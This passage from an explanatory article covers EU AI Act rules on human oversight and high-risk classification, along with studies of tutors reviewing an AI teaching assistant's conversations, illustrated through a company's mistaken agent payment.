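- interrupt the system, with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Harlow's colleague would be a poor example of such oversight, because the colleague had no information about the new bank account and no prompt before the email. But the payments agent is probably not a high-risk system, so these duties would not apply to it.

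The Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first covers uses that can seriously affect people's lives, such as choosing job applicants, grading students, or assessing creditworthiness. The second covers AI in certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the start of the duties for the first group from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the second from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

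Most office agents may fall outside both groups because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by whether they work alone for hours or could lose €18,000. Paying suppliers, preparing sales reports and sorting customer feedback are not on the list. Even in a listed area like hiring, the Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, such as putting applications into a standard format, if the system does not profile people.

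However, an employee with editing rights could change an agent's purpose, and with it the company's legal position, without the administrator or the lawyers hearing of it. Suppose Harlow's personnel department has an agent that arranges job interviews, and an employee adds one instruction, to rank the applicants. The agent may now be a high-risk system. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can also take on the duties of the system's maker.

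Other rules, including data protection law and a company's own accounting controls, still apply to agents that Article 14 does not cover. Many companies already require two people to approve a large payment. If Harlow's bank had required a second approval for the file, someone would have had a chance to stop it regardless of the agent's settings, though that person would also have needed the right account number.

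### Oversight as a job

Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that rules on human oversight assume it is feasible but say little about how it works in practice. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran in 2025, four groups of three people checked an AI system's grading of student answers. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the system's known weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

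The workshops were too short to show what happens when people do such work for months. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and comment on its behaviour.

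The tutors had plenty of freedom in how they did this and found the workload manageable, but they called the job boring and tiring and did not know whether their comments had any effect. One objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the time did not go into helping students.

In week 9, the researchers added five features to the interface and also changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments:

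| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to read | Seven tutors valued the control, but the work still felt repetitive |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | It gave the tutors a sense of community |
| Replies to the tutors' comments | Tutors found these useful but wanted them more often |
| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to collect cases to discuss |
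| Messages to students | Some tutors liked being able to intervene directly, but students could not reply |
| New instructions for the assistant | Tutors saw that their comments could have an effect, and wanted regular updates |

Seven of the eight tutors felt more competent afterwards, and the other felt no different. They spoke warmly about sharing conversations, but all but one rated the work as no more connected to other people than before, or less connected. The researchers suspect that the new page made the tutors notice how little contact they had with students.

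The changes could not remove the tutors' doubts about their own impact. The researchers used the tutors' comments to change the assistant only once, so there was no steady effect for a better screen to show. To fix this, the course team would have to act on the comments regularly and show the tutors the results.

The tutors also lacked an agreed standard. One realised he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can show overseers where they disagree and help them discuss it, but somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

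The study involved eight tutors and only about three weeks of the new interface, so it cannot show how well these changes would work elsewhere. The researchers introduced all the changes at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. They also studied how the tutors experienced the job, but not whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes.

The researchers also warn of a risk in making oversight more rewarding. Several tutors liked the job because they learned from the assistant's answers, but people who learn their standards from a system may become less able to judge it independently. A new employee at Harlow who had only seen payment files made by the agent would have the same difficulty, and someone would have to show her which record of bank details to trust before she could check a file properly.
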